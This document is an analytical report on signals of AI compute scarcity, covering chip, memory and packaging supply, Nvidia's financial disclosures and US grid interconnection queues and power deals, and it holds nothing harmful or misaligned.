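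### Answers to the five questions

This indicator's lead time is the hardest of the five to estimate. Rents respond to current shortages, but the capacity that relieves them arrives much later. IREN took about 14 months to go from groundwork to a running cluster, which it called fast. A sharp rise in rents is therefore a sign that developers who depend on renting will struggle to enlarge their training runs over the next year or so, unless capacity already under construction fills the gap. It is a weaker sign for the largest runs, because the leading developers lease clusters of 50 MW or more for four or five years and pay the one-year price only when they need extra machines.

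| Question | Rental prices | Utilization and vacancy | Compute futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | An hour to a month | Days for sold-out notices, over two months for vacancy | None once they trade |
| Lead over training compute | Up to about a year for developers who rent, little for those who own | Five or six months from booking horizons | A year or more in principle, unproven |
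| False alarms | The fall of 2024–25, read as a bubble deflating | Nvidia reports full use in weak and strong markets alike | No record yet |
| Frontier training or all computing? | All computing, with much of the recent rise from inference | All computing | All computing |
| Who can distort it? | Index makers that broker deals or sell data, and owners who publicise their best renewals | Chip suppliers, and landlords with tenants they are tied to | Traders with large positions, and neoclouds that sell heavily |
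| Timeliness | High | Medium | Potentially high |
| Reliability for scarcity of computing | High if two indices agree | Medium | Unknown |
| Reliability for which input binds | Low, unless split into parts | Low, except for reports of idle chips | Low |

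## Reading chip, memory and packaging supply

High prices for second-hand GPUs show that chips are scarce, but not what is holding up the production of new ones. Each GPU contains parts from several companies, so the number of chips deliverable, the first of the three terms that limit a cluster, is itself a minimum:

chips deliverable = the minimum of (logic dies, memory ÷ memory per chip, packaging capacity, server parts)

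The stage that sets this minimum can change while chips remain the binding constraint. Analysts still need to know which stage it is, because some stages take much longer to expand than others.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer, usually at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which prints the circuits that do the arithmetic and cuts the wafer into logic dies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes two other critical inputs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and sits right next to the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory on a common base, mostly with a TSMC process called CoWoS. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the packaged GPUs into servers, which also need plain DRAM and storage.

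| Stage | Time to produce | Time to add capacity | Signal | Publisher and frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafer | 3–4 months | 2–3 years or more | Sales | TSMC, monthly |
| Memory | 5–6 months for HBM | 2–3 years | Contract prices | TrendForce, quarterly |
| Packaging | 1–2 months | 1–2 years | Statements on capacity | TSMC, quarterly |
| Server assembly | Several weeks | Under a year | Delivery times; inventories and purchase commitments | Sellers and buyers, irregularly; Nvidia, quarterly |

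The durations are approximate, since manufacturers seldom publish exact ones. Manufacturers produce logic and memory in parallel, so a server takes roughly seven to nine months from the first wafer. A memory shortage in summer mostly affects the clusters that open the following spring.

New capacity also takes longer to build than it used to. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of 42 companies' disclosures by the data vendor SEC-API.io, puts the wait for chipmaking tools at 12 to 24 months, up from about six, so even a manufacturer with a factory ready for equipment can't expand quickly. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, expects to make about 30% more of them in 2027, which limits how fast its customers can expand.

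### Memory prices in 2026

The market research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers negotiate with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. Its main series covers conventional DRAM rather than HBM, but the series is still relevant to AI because the same manufacturers make both, and a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM.

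| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | TrendForce, January 2026 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | Outcome; the January forecast was 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Outcome |
| Q3 2026 | Probably under 25% | Inferred from DRAM makers' revenue, up 24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast |
| Q1 to Q4 2027 | +5–10%, +3–8%, 0–5%, 0–5% | Forecast |

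The early figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), and the outcomes for the first two quarters of 2026 come from the SEC-API.io review. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports third-quarter revenue, which grew mainly because prices rose. The 2027 forecast is from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At the midpoints, prices more than tripled in the first half of 2026. TrendForce's January forecast correctly predicted a rise but got its size badly wrong, so its 2027 figures warrant a wide margin of error.

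Supply probably wasn't catching up in the second half of the year, despite a sharp slowdown in price growth that would normally suggest it was. MegaObzor reports that long-term contracts with price limits covered nearly half of the memory that customers bought. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that server memory was still short in the fourth quarter, and that some sellers' prices lagged the market because of such limits. Phone and PC makers were also close to the most they could pay.

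With prices held down, memory makers rationed supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That figure more likely describes what was left for customers without long-term contracts than total output, since the makers were moving production to servers rather than closing factories. When makers ration, the share of an order they agree to fill is a better measure of scarcity than the price, though nobody publishes it regularly.

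HBM prices seem to have risen faster than other DRAM prices. TrendForce expected DRAM prices including HBM to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, five points more than conventional DRAM alone. For 2027, it put the price of HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, the memory in a GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

Such prices can shift the binding constraint even if the supply of power and money stays the same. The hypothetical company from the opening section could afford 889,000 GPUs but had power for only 800,000. If more expensive memory raises the installed cost of a GPU by 15%, the same budget buys only 773,000, and money replaces power as the binding constraint.

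TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) implies an extreme version of this. It estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by 98% and then 50%. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and only $95 in 2027. Memory makers would receive more than the whole increase in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the expansion plans of nearly every other supplier, so the 68% is probably too high. Even if memory's share were much smaller, spending could grow much faster than the number of GPUs.

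### How long the memory shortage could last

SK Hynix has the most pessimistic forecast. Its chief executive, Kwak, expects the worst shortage in the industry's history in 2027 and expects demand to exceed capacity beyond 2030, according to the SEC-API.io review. Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, said he could not see when supply would catch up. TrendForce expects prices to be almost flat by late 2027, and the research firm Counterpoint expects them to stabilise around the middle of that year.

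These views are less contradictory than they look, because prices can level off at three or four times their old level while customers still can't get all the memory they want. But SK Hynix benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they'll then sign longer contracts at higher prices. It has also raised $26.5 billion for new capacity, which should help end the shortage.

Customers' financial commitments are better evidence of a lasting shortage than suppliers' forecasts. Micron has $22 billion in customer deposits and commitments, and eight customers have promised at least $93.9 billion to SanDisk, which makes flash storage. Buyers would not commit this much if they expected plentiful supply next year. Their contracts suggest the shortage will last through 2027 and perhaps into 2028. There is little evidence besides Kwak's statement that it will last until 2030, and memory makers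 have often overbuilt after a boom.

### What shares of capacity reveal

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. For these companies to double their output, total packaging and HBM capacity would have to grow by about 80%, even if every other customer left. They could get the extra logic by outbidding phone and PC makers for about 14% of the wafers those customers use. Packaging and HBM therefore limit growth more than logic does, at least until AI uses a much larger share of the wafers.

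However, a high share does not prove a shortage, because AI can use nearly all of a component that is in surplus. The 90% share for HBM also makes that market look more separate than it is, since memory makers can convert DRAM lines to HBM, as they did in 2026 at the expense of phones and PCs. Logic can be scarce even though AI uses little of it. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) found that the most advanced wafers were in tight supply in late 2025.

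The shares don't show whether packaging or memory is the tighter constraint either, because both are around 90%. Costs and margins are better evidence. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Part of memory's increase may only reflect newer chips carrying more of it. The figures for 2026 are stronger evidence that memory was scarce. In one quarter Micron raised its prices by about 60% while its volume grew by a few per cent, and its gross margin reached 85%. Nvidia expected its own margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% because of higher component costs. When scarcity raises the price of a finished product, the supplier of the scarcest part usually keeps most of the gain, and in 2026 most of it went to memory makers.

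Packaging was still in short supply, but the shortage was shrinking. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a lack of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. The SEC-API.io review calls packaging the one link in the supply chain that is easing. It forecasts that a shortfall of about 20% will narrow to 10% by the end of 2026 and disappear during 2027. Nvidia evidently did not want to rely on that forecast. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that the company agreed to deals worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more with another, SPIL. A third supplier, Kinsus, is to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's substrates, the boards under the chips, more than 3.5 times.

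TSMC's monthly sales are the most frequent official figure in the supply chain, and the company publishes them about ten days after each month ends. In July 2026 they were up 44.7%. Strong sales are a poor measure of unmet demand because they include phone chips and price increases, and because a factory at full capacity cannot sell more chips however many orders are waiting. A sudden drop would be more informative, as it could give a few months' warning that chip designers had cut their orders.

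New wording about shortages deserves more weight in a formal filing than in a remark on an earnings call, because lawyers check filings. Thirty of the 42 companies in the SEC-API.io review mentioned a supply constraint, but only five (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and HPE) did so in a formal filing. AMD's 2026 filing warned of an industry-wide memory shortage, a phrase that none of its peers had used in 2023 to 2025. The review also calls memory the binding constraint on AI computing as a whole. Its evidence is that memory makers have sold out, which shows that memory is scarce but not that it is scarcer than power.

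### Nvidia's commitments and inventories

Nvidia buys from every stage of the chain, and its quarterly reports arrive three to five weeks after the quarter ends. Their most useful figure is Nvidia's supply commitments, the components and manufacturing capacity it has promised to buy. These were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to the company commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. They rose to $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, then reached $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

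Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory purchases. This suggests it is paying to get around a shortage, because a buyer who expected easy supply would not commit so far ahead. AMD's commitments tripled in 2026 and Broadcom's rose from almost nothing to $128 billion, so Nvidia's increase does not just reflect business taken from rivals. These commitments are binding contracts, which makes them harder to inflate than customers' orders, which can count the same demand twice. But they may still overstate demand if each chip designer is reserving parts for customers that only one of them will win.

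The payment schedule gives a rough forecast of chip output. About $203 billion in commitments falls due in Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. That is already 1.7 times Nvidia's annual cost of sales, which is $117 billion at the rate of the quarter to October 2026. The ratio is consistent with the company's forecast that revenue will grow by about 75%. Because memory prices have risen so much, the number of chips will probably grow more slowly than either the commitments or revenue.

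Nvidia's inventories rose 60% in nine months, from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026, the latter from a copy of its filing at OpenCapital. This doesn't by itself show that unsold chips were piling up, because quarterly cost of sales grew just as fast, from $15.2 billion to $24.1 billion. The stock would have lasted about 119 days on both dates.

Nvidia was also about to launch Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Production takes half a year or more, so many parts for a product that ships in autumn have to be in stock by July. Rubin then brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. The next increase in inventories is also partly predictable. In October Nvidia had $69 billion of commitments due by late January, though some of that may be for capacity rather than parts, while its forecasts for that quarter imply a cost of sales of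 only about $37 billion. A jump in January's inventories would therefore not by itself indicate a glut.

The notes to Nvidia's accounts divide its inventories into raw materials, work in progress and finished goods. Raw materials and work in progress should rise before a launch. It would be much more worrying if finished goods grew, both in total and in days of sales, while commitments fell.

### Telling a chip shortage from a power shortage

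In a chip shortage, delivery times and prices rise together. In a power shortage, buyers postpone deliveries, and finished GPUs accumulate in warehouses, first at the cloud companies, then at the server makers and finally at Nvidia. Delivery times shorten and discounts appear, even though demand for computing has not weakened.

Chip prices can lag changes in supply, however. Nvidia honoured existing orders at the agreed prices in 2026 and absorbed the higher cost of memory. It told customers to expect increases of more than 15% from the start of 2027, according to the SEC-API.io review. An analyst who sees those increases in spring 2027 could mistake them for a new shortage, when they mostly pass on memory costs from 2026. Delivery times react sooner, but no one publishes a regular series, so analysts piece them together from occasional disclosures by server makers, distributors and buyers.

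The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August Supermicro blamed disappointing revenue on customers who were delayed by shortages of power, cooling and networking. It had over $60 billion of new orders, so demand was not the problem, and a power constraint should leave servers waiting for buildings in this way. By November, though, Nvidia was reporting demand above supply and said that hyperscalers had brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. If that is right, the largest buyers had powered space ready. But Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the first customers for a new chip are likely to be the best prepared.

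Nvidia's financial guarantees suggest that it expects the constraint to move. It has guaranteed payments on about 4.25 GW of data centre capacity that SB Energy is developing in Ohio for OpenAI, with a maximum exposure of $105 billion, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said land, power and buildings would be a priority in future financing deals. Nvidia would have little reason to take that risk if it expected only chips to be scarce. The first guarantee takes effect in fiscal 2029, so the deal is evidence about power and money in 2028 and later rather than in 2026.

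Finished chips could also pile up because customers cannot pay for them. The first sign may be a rise in Nvidia's receivables, the money customers owe for goods already delivered. These equaled 53 days of sales in October 2025 and about 60 days in July 2026. The timing of shipments could explain a change of that size, but a further rise would suggest that the constraint is money rather than power.

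### When export controls set the limit

American export controls, rather than manufacturing capacity, limit how many advanced chips can be delivered to China. TSMC could double its packaging capacity without increasing the number of B300s that can legally be sold there. A Chinese developer can therefore be short of chips while an American developer with the same suppliers is short of power or money. The controls also cover HBM and chipmaking tools, so Chinese chip designers face shortages earlier in the supply chain.

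Global signals are not much use for detecting a shortage of computing power in China. The best local signal is the premium that Chinese buyers pay for systems such as the B300. Nvidia's Chinese sales are a poor substitute. In November 2025 Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said that large orders from China had not materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition there, according to the call summary at Climateer Invest. Low sales could therefore reflect American rules, Chinese policy or better local chips, and only the first necessarily means that developers lack computing power.

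A change in the rules can shift the constraint in China within weeks, much faster than a new factory could, but it would not increase the supply of chips. As long as memory and packaging are short worldwide, most GPUs newly allowed into China would be diverted from other buyers. Nvidia assumes no data centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts, so an analyst who relies on them should lower the expected supply for other countries if the controls are relaxed.

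### Answers to the five questions

Because chips, memory and packaging take a long time to produce, signals from the supply chain give earlier warning than most rental prices do. Memory sold in January cannot be part of a working cluster until some months later, and purchase commitments reach years ahead. The lead times in the table are estimates based on these production times and assume that the buildings are ready.

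| Question | Memory contract prices | TSMC's sales and statements | Nvidia's commitments and inventories | GPU delivery times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | None for forecasts, up to a quarter for outcomes | About 10 days for sales, a few weeks for statements | Three to five weeks | Irregular |
| Lead over training compute | Three to nine months | Three to six months for sales, a year or more for capacity plans | One to three years for commitments, a few months for inventories | Equal to the wait itself |
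| False alarms | Slower price growth in late 2026, easily read as easing | Sales growth from phones or higher prices | Inventory growth before a launch | Delays caused by a new product |
| Frontier training or all computing? | All computing, including phones and PCs | All computing, including phones | Mostly AI, both training and inference | AI, both training and inference |
| Who can distort it? | Memory makers that ration supply or talk up the shortage | TSMC, to a small extent | Nvidia, through the timing of contracts | Sellers who want to hurry customers |
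| Timeliness | High | High | Medium | Potentially high |
| Reliability for scarcity of chips | High when prices rise, low when they level off | Medium | High for commitments, low for inventories alone | Medium |
| Reliability for which input binds | Low | Low | Medium, if finished goods are separated out | High when combined with counts of idle chips |

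## Reading grid connection queues and power purchase deals

A large grid connection takes years to arrange, so its paperwork should give a much earlier sign of a power shortage than idle GPUs, which appear only once chips have arrived without power to run them. The most quoted figure of this kind is the 474 gigawatts (GW) of new demand that developers had applied to connect to the Texas grid by July 2026. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) notes that this is more than five times the grid's record peak. Developers will probably never build most of these projects, and the figure is easy to confuse with that of a second queue of about the same size.

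### Two queues with opposite meanings

An interconnection queue is a list of projects that have asked to connect to a grid. Power plants and batteries wait in one queue and large consumers, such as data centres, in another. Growth in the generation queue means that more supply may be coming, and growth in the consumer queue means more demand, so an analyst who confuses the queues will mistake one for the other.

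| | Power plants and batteries | Large consumers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas queue, early 2026 | 454 GW | About 410 GW, of which 87% data centres |
| Typical wait | Over five years across the US | Five to seven years, by some developers' hopes |
| Record so far | 13% of the US capacity requested in 2000–2020 was running by the end of 2025 | 3.9 GW drawing power in Texas in March 2026 |

The Texas totals come from ERCOT (2026), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs the state's main grid.

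Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard American statistics on power plants waiting to connect to the grid once a year. According to the American Public Power Association, the July 2026 edition counted 2,061 GW in the queue, 10% less than a year before. Developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020. Over 40% drop out even after signing an interconnection agreement, the contract a plant needs before it can connect. The median plant needed well over three years to sign that contract and more than five to start operating.

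*AI infrastructure supply and demand* cites a median wait of 61 months from request to operation as evidence that electricity will limit AI from 2027. This figure is almost certainly for power plants, because Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, gives nearly the same wait for them, 60 months. That wait was 20 months in 2005. A data centre's wait could be shorter or longer. According to 半导体产业纵横, the turbine maker GE Vernova said in September 2026 that some projects hoped to connect to the grid in five to seven years but had no firm commitment yet.

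In Texas, a large consumer goes through roughly these stages, based on the categories in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026):

1. The developer files a request through the local utility.
2. The utility studies how the site would affect the grid, and ERCOT reviews the studies.
3. ERCOT approves the studies, and the utility builds whatever lines and substations the site needs.
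4. ERCOT gives its approval to energize, which lets the site switch on its connection.
5. The site draws power, usually a little at first and more as its buildings fill.

By March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to energize and had observed 3.9 GW in operation, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* by lli-radar, an independent tracker that compiles ERCOT's slides. The 3.9 GW figure overstates how much the sites have drawn at any one time, because ERCOT adds up each site's highest consumption to date and the sites did not all peak at once.

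### Why the queue is longer than the demand

ERCOT's queue of large consumers held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It more than doubled over the next eight months. The supply of everything a data centre needs, from chips to transformers, grew far more slowly.

A place in the queue is cheap compared with what it might be worth. Most large projects had to post $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter ERCOT's next study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is 0.1% of the cost of the data centre at Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, and less than one day's revenue at the price in IREN's five-year contract. A developer who doesn't know which of three sites will get power first can easily afford to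 hold a place for all three.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to prove that they control their site and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. They do not have to disclose duplicate requests in other states, such as Ohio.

Long waits also lengthen the queue, because a developer facing, say, a five-year wait has to apply now for any site it might want in 2031, and each precautionary request delays later applicants. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, a procedure it designed for a queue of 40 to 50. It received 225 new requests in 2025, and each study was out of date almost as soon as it was finished because other projects had joined nearby, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

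### An Ohio tariff and a Texas audit

Since July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the energy they say they will need, even if they use less, as WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026) describes. Developers that leave early also face exit fees. AEP had projected 30,000 megawatts (MW) of new data centre demand, but once these terms applied, developers signed agreements for only 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of that, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

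The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in court, says the 30,000 MW was speculative from the start. If so, the tariff deterred fewer real projects than AEP claims, but there is more reason to distrust raw pipeline figures, since a large utility had been planning around one it could not support.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, first tried to screen its queue by replacing one-by-one studies with Batch Zero, a joint study of all the projects that met certain conditions. By September 2026, ERCOT had admitted 362 projects totaling 191.8 GW and excluded 373 totaling more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). These numbers were preliminary because developers could dispute their exclusion.

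By then Governor Greg Abbott had intervened, ordering an audit on 3 August of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and said it would not let data centres energize until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the permit freeze ended on 16 November, before the audit was complete.

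By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings a week later. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let it publish their individual answers. The high response rate is weak evidence that the projects are real, since filling in a survey is easy and a developer that ignores it can lose its connection. The amount of the 191.8 GW that passes ERCOT's separate check of leases, deeds and permits is a better test.

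Political decisions like these can distort the signal for months. Approvals fell in the autumn because the governor stopped them, but an analyst could mistake the drop for a sign of weaker demand. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the pause may also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January 2027, so the next drop in approvals may also have a political cause.

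### From 474 gigawatts to a plausible number

The rates from these examples are enough to estimate roughly how much Texas demand is real. No good published rate exists for duplicates alone, so the first step must remove duplicates and speculative projects together. The low case uses the share of AEP Ohio's pipeline that signed, and the high case uses the capacity that ERCOT admitted to Batch Zero.

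| Step | Rate | Low case, GW | High case, GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw requests | – | 474 | 474 |
| After duplicates and speculative projects | 19% signed in Ohio; 191.8 GW admitted in Texas | 89 | 192 |
| After later withdrawals | 60% stay, as with power plants that have signed | 53 | 115 |
| Power drawn so far by approved sites | 43%, or 3.9 of 9.0 GW | 23 | 49 |

The result is 5% to 10% of the headline figure. Several of the rates come from other settings. The withdrawal rate, for example, comes from power plants, and data centres with a tenant may be less likely to withdraw. The 43% covers sites that are still filling up, so the share should rise, and the third row is a better guide to peak demand once they are full. The high case assumes that every project in Batch Zero will sign a contract.

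Even the low estimate is six times what large consumers were drawing in March 2026, and it would raise the state's record peak of 91 GW by a quarter. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media. Supplying 23 GW of demand over several years looks difficult but feasible, whereas supplying 474 GW would be hopeless, so the raw queue is not proof that power is the binding constraint.

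### Waits, contracts and deposits

Waiting times are harder to inflate than queue lengths because developers cannot change the average much by filing duplicate applications. But the median wait for plants that started operating in 2025 reflects the procedures of several years ago, because most of those plants applied around 2020.

Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) proposes a faster measure, the time projects spend in the queue before they withdraw. For power plants, the median fell from 40 months in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 21 in the first half of 2026. The newsletter attributes this to new federal rules that expose weak projects earlier. The median may also have fallen partly because developers withdrew more than 750 GW of projects in 2025. Once the oldest projects are gone, any that withdraw later will have spent less time in the queue.

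Signed agreements are usually much better evidence than requests. AEP, the parent of AEP Ohio, had 28 GW of large customers under contract in October 2025 and 56 GW in February 2026. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* reported that its chief executive called these gigawatts "not speculative". *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) put the total at 84 GW by October 2026. AEP has an interest in high figures because they justify spending on which it earns a return.

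The latest increase came mainly from a single 10.4 GW site in Ohio. Its developer, SB Energy, had no data centre in operation and postponed its share sale in September. SB Energy has agreed to pay $4.2 billion for the transmission lines, and power should start to flow in 2029, according to AEP Ohio (2026). That commitment is large enough to rule out idle speculation. But SB Energy also expects to spend $174 billion on data centres over about six years, as 半导体产业纵横 reports, and it depends on outside finance. If lenders refuse, an eighth of AEP's contracted demand could disappear without any change to the grid. A signed agreement shows that a developer wants the power at the stated price, but the analyst still has to check whether it can pay for the rest of the site.

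Deposits are better evidence of demand when developers lose more by leaving the queue. Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdraws gets back only 20% of its remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Withdrawing a 1 GW project from Batch Zero would cost up to $40 million. Regulators may allow larger refunds to shrink the queue. If they do, many projects will probably leave at once, and the sudden drop will reflect the refund rule more than any change in demand.

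### What a power purchase agreement reveals

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a named plant or supplier. Announcements usually lead with the number of megawatts, but the price, delivery date and state of the plant are more useful for identifying the binding constraint.

Companies seldom disclose the price in a power purchase deal, but when it is known, an analyst can compare it with the market price for the same region and years. An AI developer that is short of power should be willing to pay double the market price, because electricity costs little compared with what a GPU earns. A GB300 accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of a site's power, so if electricity rose from 7 to 14 cents a kilowatt-hour, the GPU would cost about 15 cents more an hour to run. IREN's contract earns $5.23 per GPU-hour. If buyers in a region are signing for immediate delivery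 at close to the market price, power is probably not the binding constraint there.

A high price does not by itself show that power is scarce. A buyer may pay extra for low-carbon electricity or a price fixed for 20 years, and its credit also affects the terms. In leases of powered sites, for example, Anthropic pays the landlord TeraWulf about $2.37 million a year per megawatt, while Amazon pays another landlord, Cipher, about $1.22 million. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* links the gap to Anthropic's lack of a credit rating. An analyst who attributed the higher rent to scarce power would overstate the scarcity.

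What a power deal indicates depends on whether the plant already exists. Amazon wants to take half of a Texas nuclear plant's output without going through the grid. State regulators have until 12 December 2026 to decide, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. ERCOT recommends approval with a 30-minute emergency cut-off. A deal like this suggests that the buyer is in a hurry, but it adds no supply, so it would relieve Amazon's shortage partly by leaving less power for other customers. In ERCOT's modelling, the grid's reserve margin falls by less than one percentage point.

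A contract with an unbuilt plant adds supply only if the plant is finished. Based on completion rates in the power-plant queue, the analyst should count perhaps 13% of the capacity if the plant has only applied for a connection and less than 60% if it has signed an interconnection agreement. A contract might well improve those odds, but a plant that starts delivering power in 2031 still can't supply a training run in 2028.

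Similar deals suggest that data centres outside the United States also face waits for grid power. In Japan, the power company JERA plans to host up to 400 MW of AI equipment next to an existing plant in Chiba, to reduce the wait for new grid capacity. The partners have signed only a memorandum of understanding and aim to start around 2028. In Malaysia, the data centre operator DayOne is studying up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation in Selangor with a subsidiary of the national utility. Neither plan includes a queue length or a median wait, so they are weaker evidence than the Texas and Ohio figures.

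Analysts should also check whether a deal's megawatts refer to grid supply or computing capacity, because adding the two together gives a meaningless total. For example, the developer AIB signed a 15-year supply contract for 65 MW from the grid and then leased 50 MW of computing capacity to the neocloud Nebius. The remaining 15 MW presumably goes to cooling and losses.

### Paying to bypass the grid

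A developer that cannot wait for the utility can generate its own power on site. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, a gas plant would add 2% to 5% to the cost of a $50 billion site. Turbine prices have risen since then, and fuel and backup machines cost extra, but delay costs far more. On IREN's terms, a gigawatt would bring in $22 billion a year, so opening six weeks sooner would generate enough revenue to cover even a $2.5 billion plant.

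Because the premium is small compared with the cost of waiting, it makes sense for developers to build on-site plants even where the grid is only a year or two late. Such plants show that grid connections are slow, but not that the total supply of power limits training. If they open on time, they are evidence against that limit. Kern concludes that the Texas projects getting built are those with their own power and a customer.

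Many of these plants face obstacles that money cannot easily remove. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus planned for 2028, is supposed to run on gas fuel cells. The pipeline that feeds them was due in September 2026, but permit problems have delayed it until February 2027, according to 半导体产业纵横. Construction of the data centre can continue in the meantime. Oracle, the future tenant, has told the developer that it wants the right to pay later if the site is late. A power delay could therefore leave the developer carrying its debts for longer without rent.

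On-site power does not always avoid the queue either. NRG, a power company, wants to build a 1.2 GW gas plant alongside a new Texas data centre, and ERCOT included the project in Batch Zero, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026). Only sites that never connect to the grid may avoid the audit, and they need enough spare generators to cover every breakdown.

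### An auction at its ceiling

PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., buys its reserves in advance through a capacity auction. Power plants offer to be available during a future year, and large customers can offer to cut their use on request. PJM aims to buy enough that a shortage should occur no more than once in ten years. If offers are scarce, the price rises, which is supposed to encourage new plants.

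In its July 2026 auction for the year starting June 2028, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW of capacity at the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day and fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. According to mestes, in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*, the previous auction also reached its price cap, then $333.44, and fell 6,516 MW short. The price fell by 2.5% while the shortfall grew by 5%, so the shortfall is the more useful indicator when an auction reaches its price cap.

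A shortfall means that demand is growing faster than supply across a whole region, and data centres are a large part of the reason. The market monitor estimates that they account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). A shortfall does not mean that there will be blackouts or that PJM will refuse new data centres. The grid would still have a reserve margin of 14.7%, but it would run with more risk.

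High capacity prices will not deter AI developers. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity adds less than three cents to the hourly cost of a GB300. High prices also don't seem to attract enough new supply. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy says the system fails to bring new plants online or encourage customers to cut demand. PJM will therefore have to find capacity in other ways, and it has been planning a special purchase outside the auction.

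### Does power bind, or only cost more?

*AI infrastructure supply and demand* forecasts that electricity will replace memory as the main limit from 2027. The 61-month wait it cites is for the wrong queue, and the PJM shortfall it cites is a loss of safety margin. Its best evidence is a paragraph on the availability of power that Microsoft added to its 2026 annual filing, since Microsoft has nothing obvious to gain from the admission. TeraWulf's chief executive calls access to power "the defining constraint", but the company has an obvious interest in that claim because it rents out sites that have power.

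Morgan Stanley's forecast supports the same view and accounts for bypasses. In September 2026 the bank expected American data centres to need 97 GW of additional power from 2026 to 2028. After counting capacity under construction, the grid and on-site generation, it still found a shortfall of 33 GW. That would be a serious constraint if the demand is real, but the shortfall would disappear without any new power plants if developers lack the money or chips for a third of those data centres.

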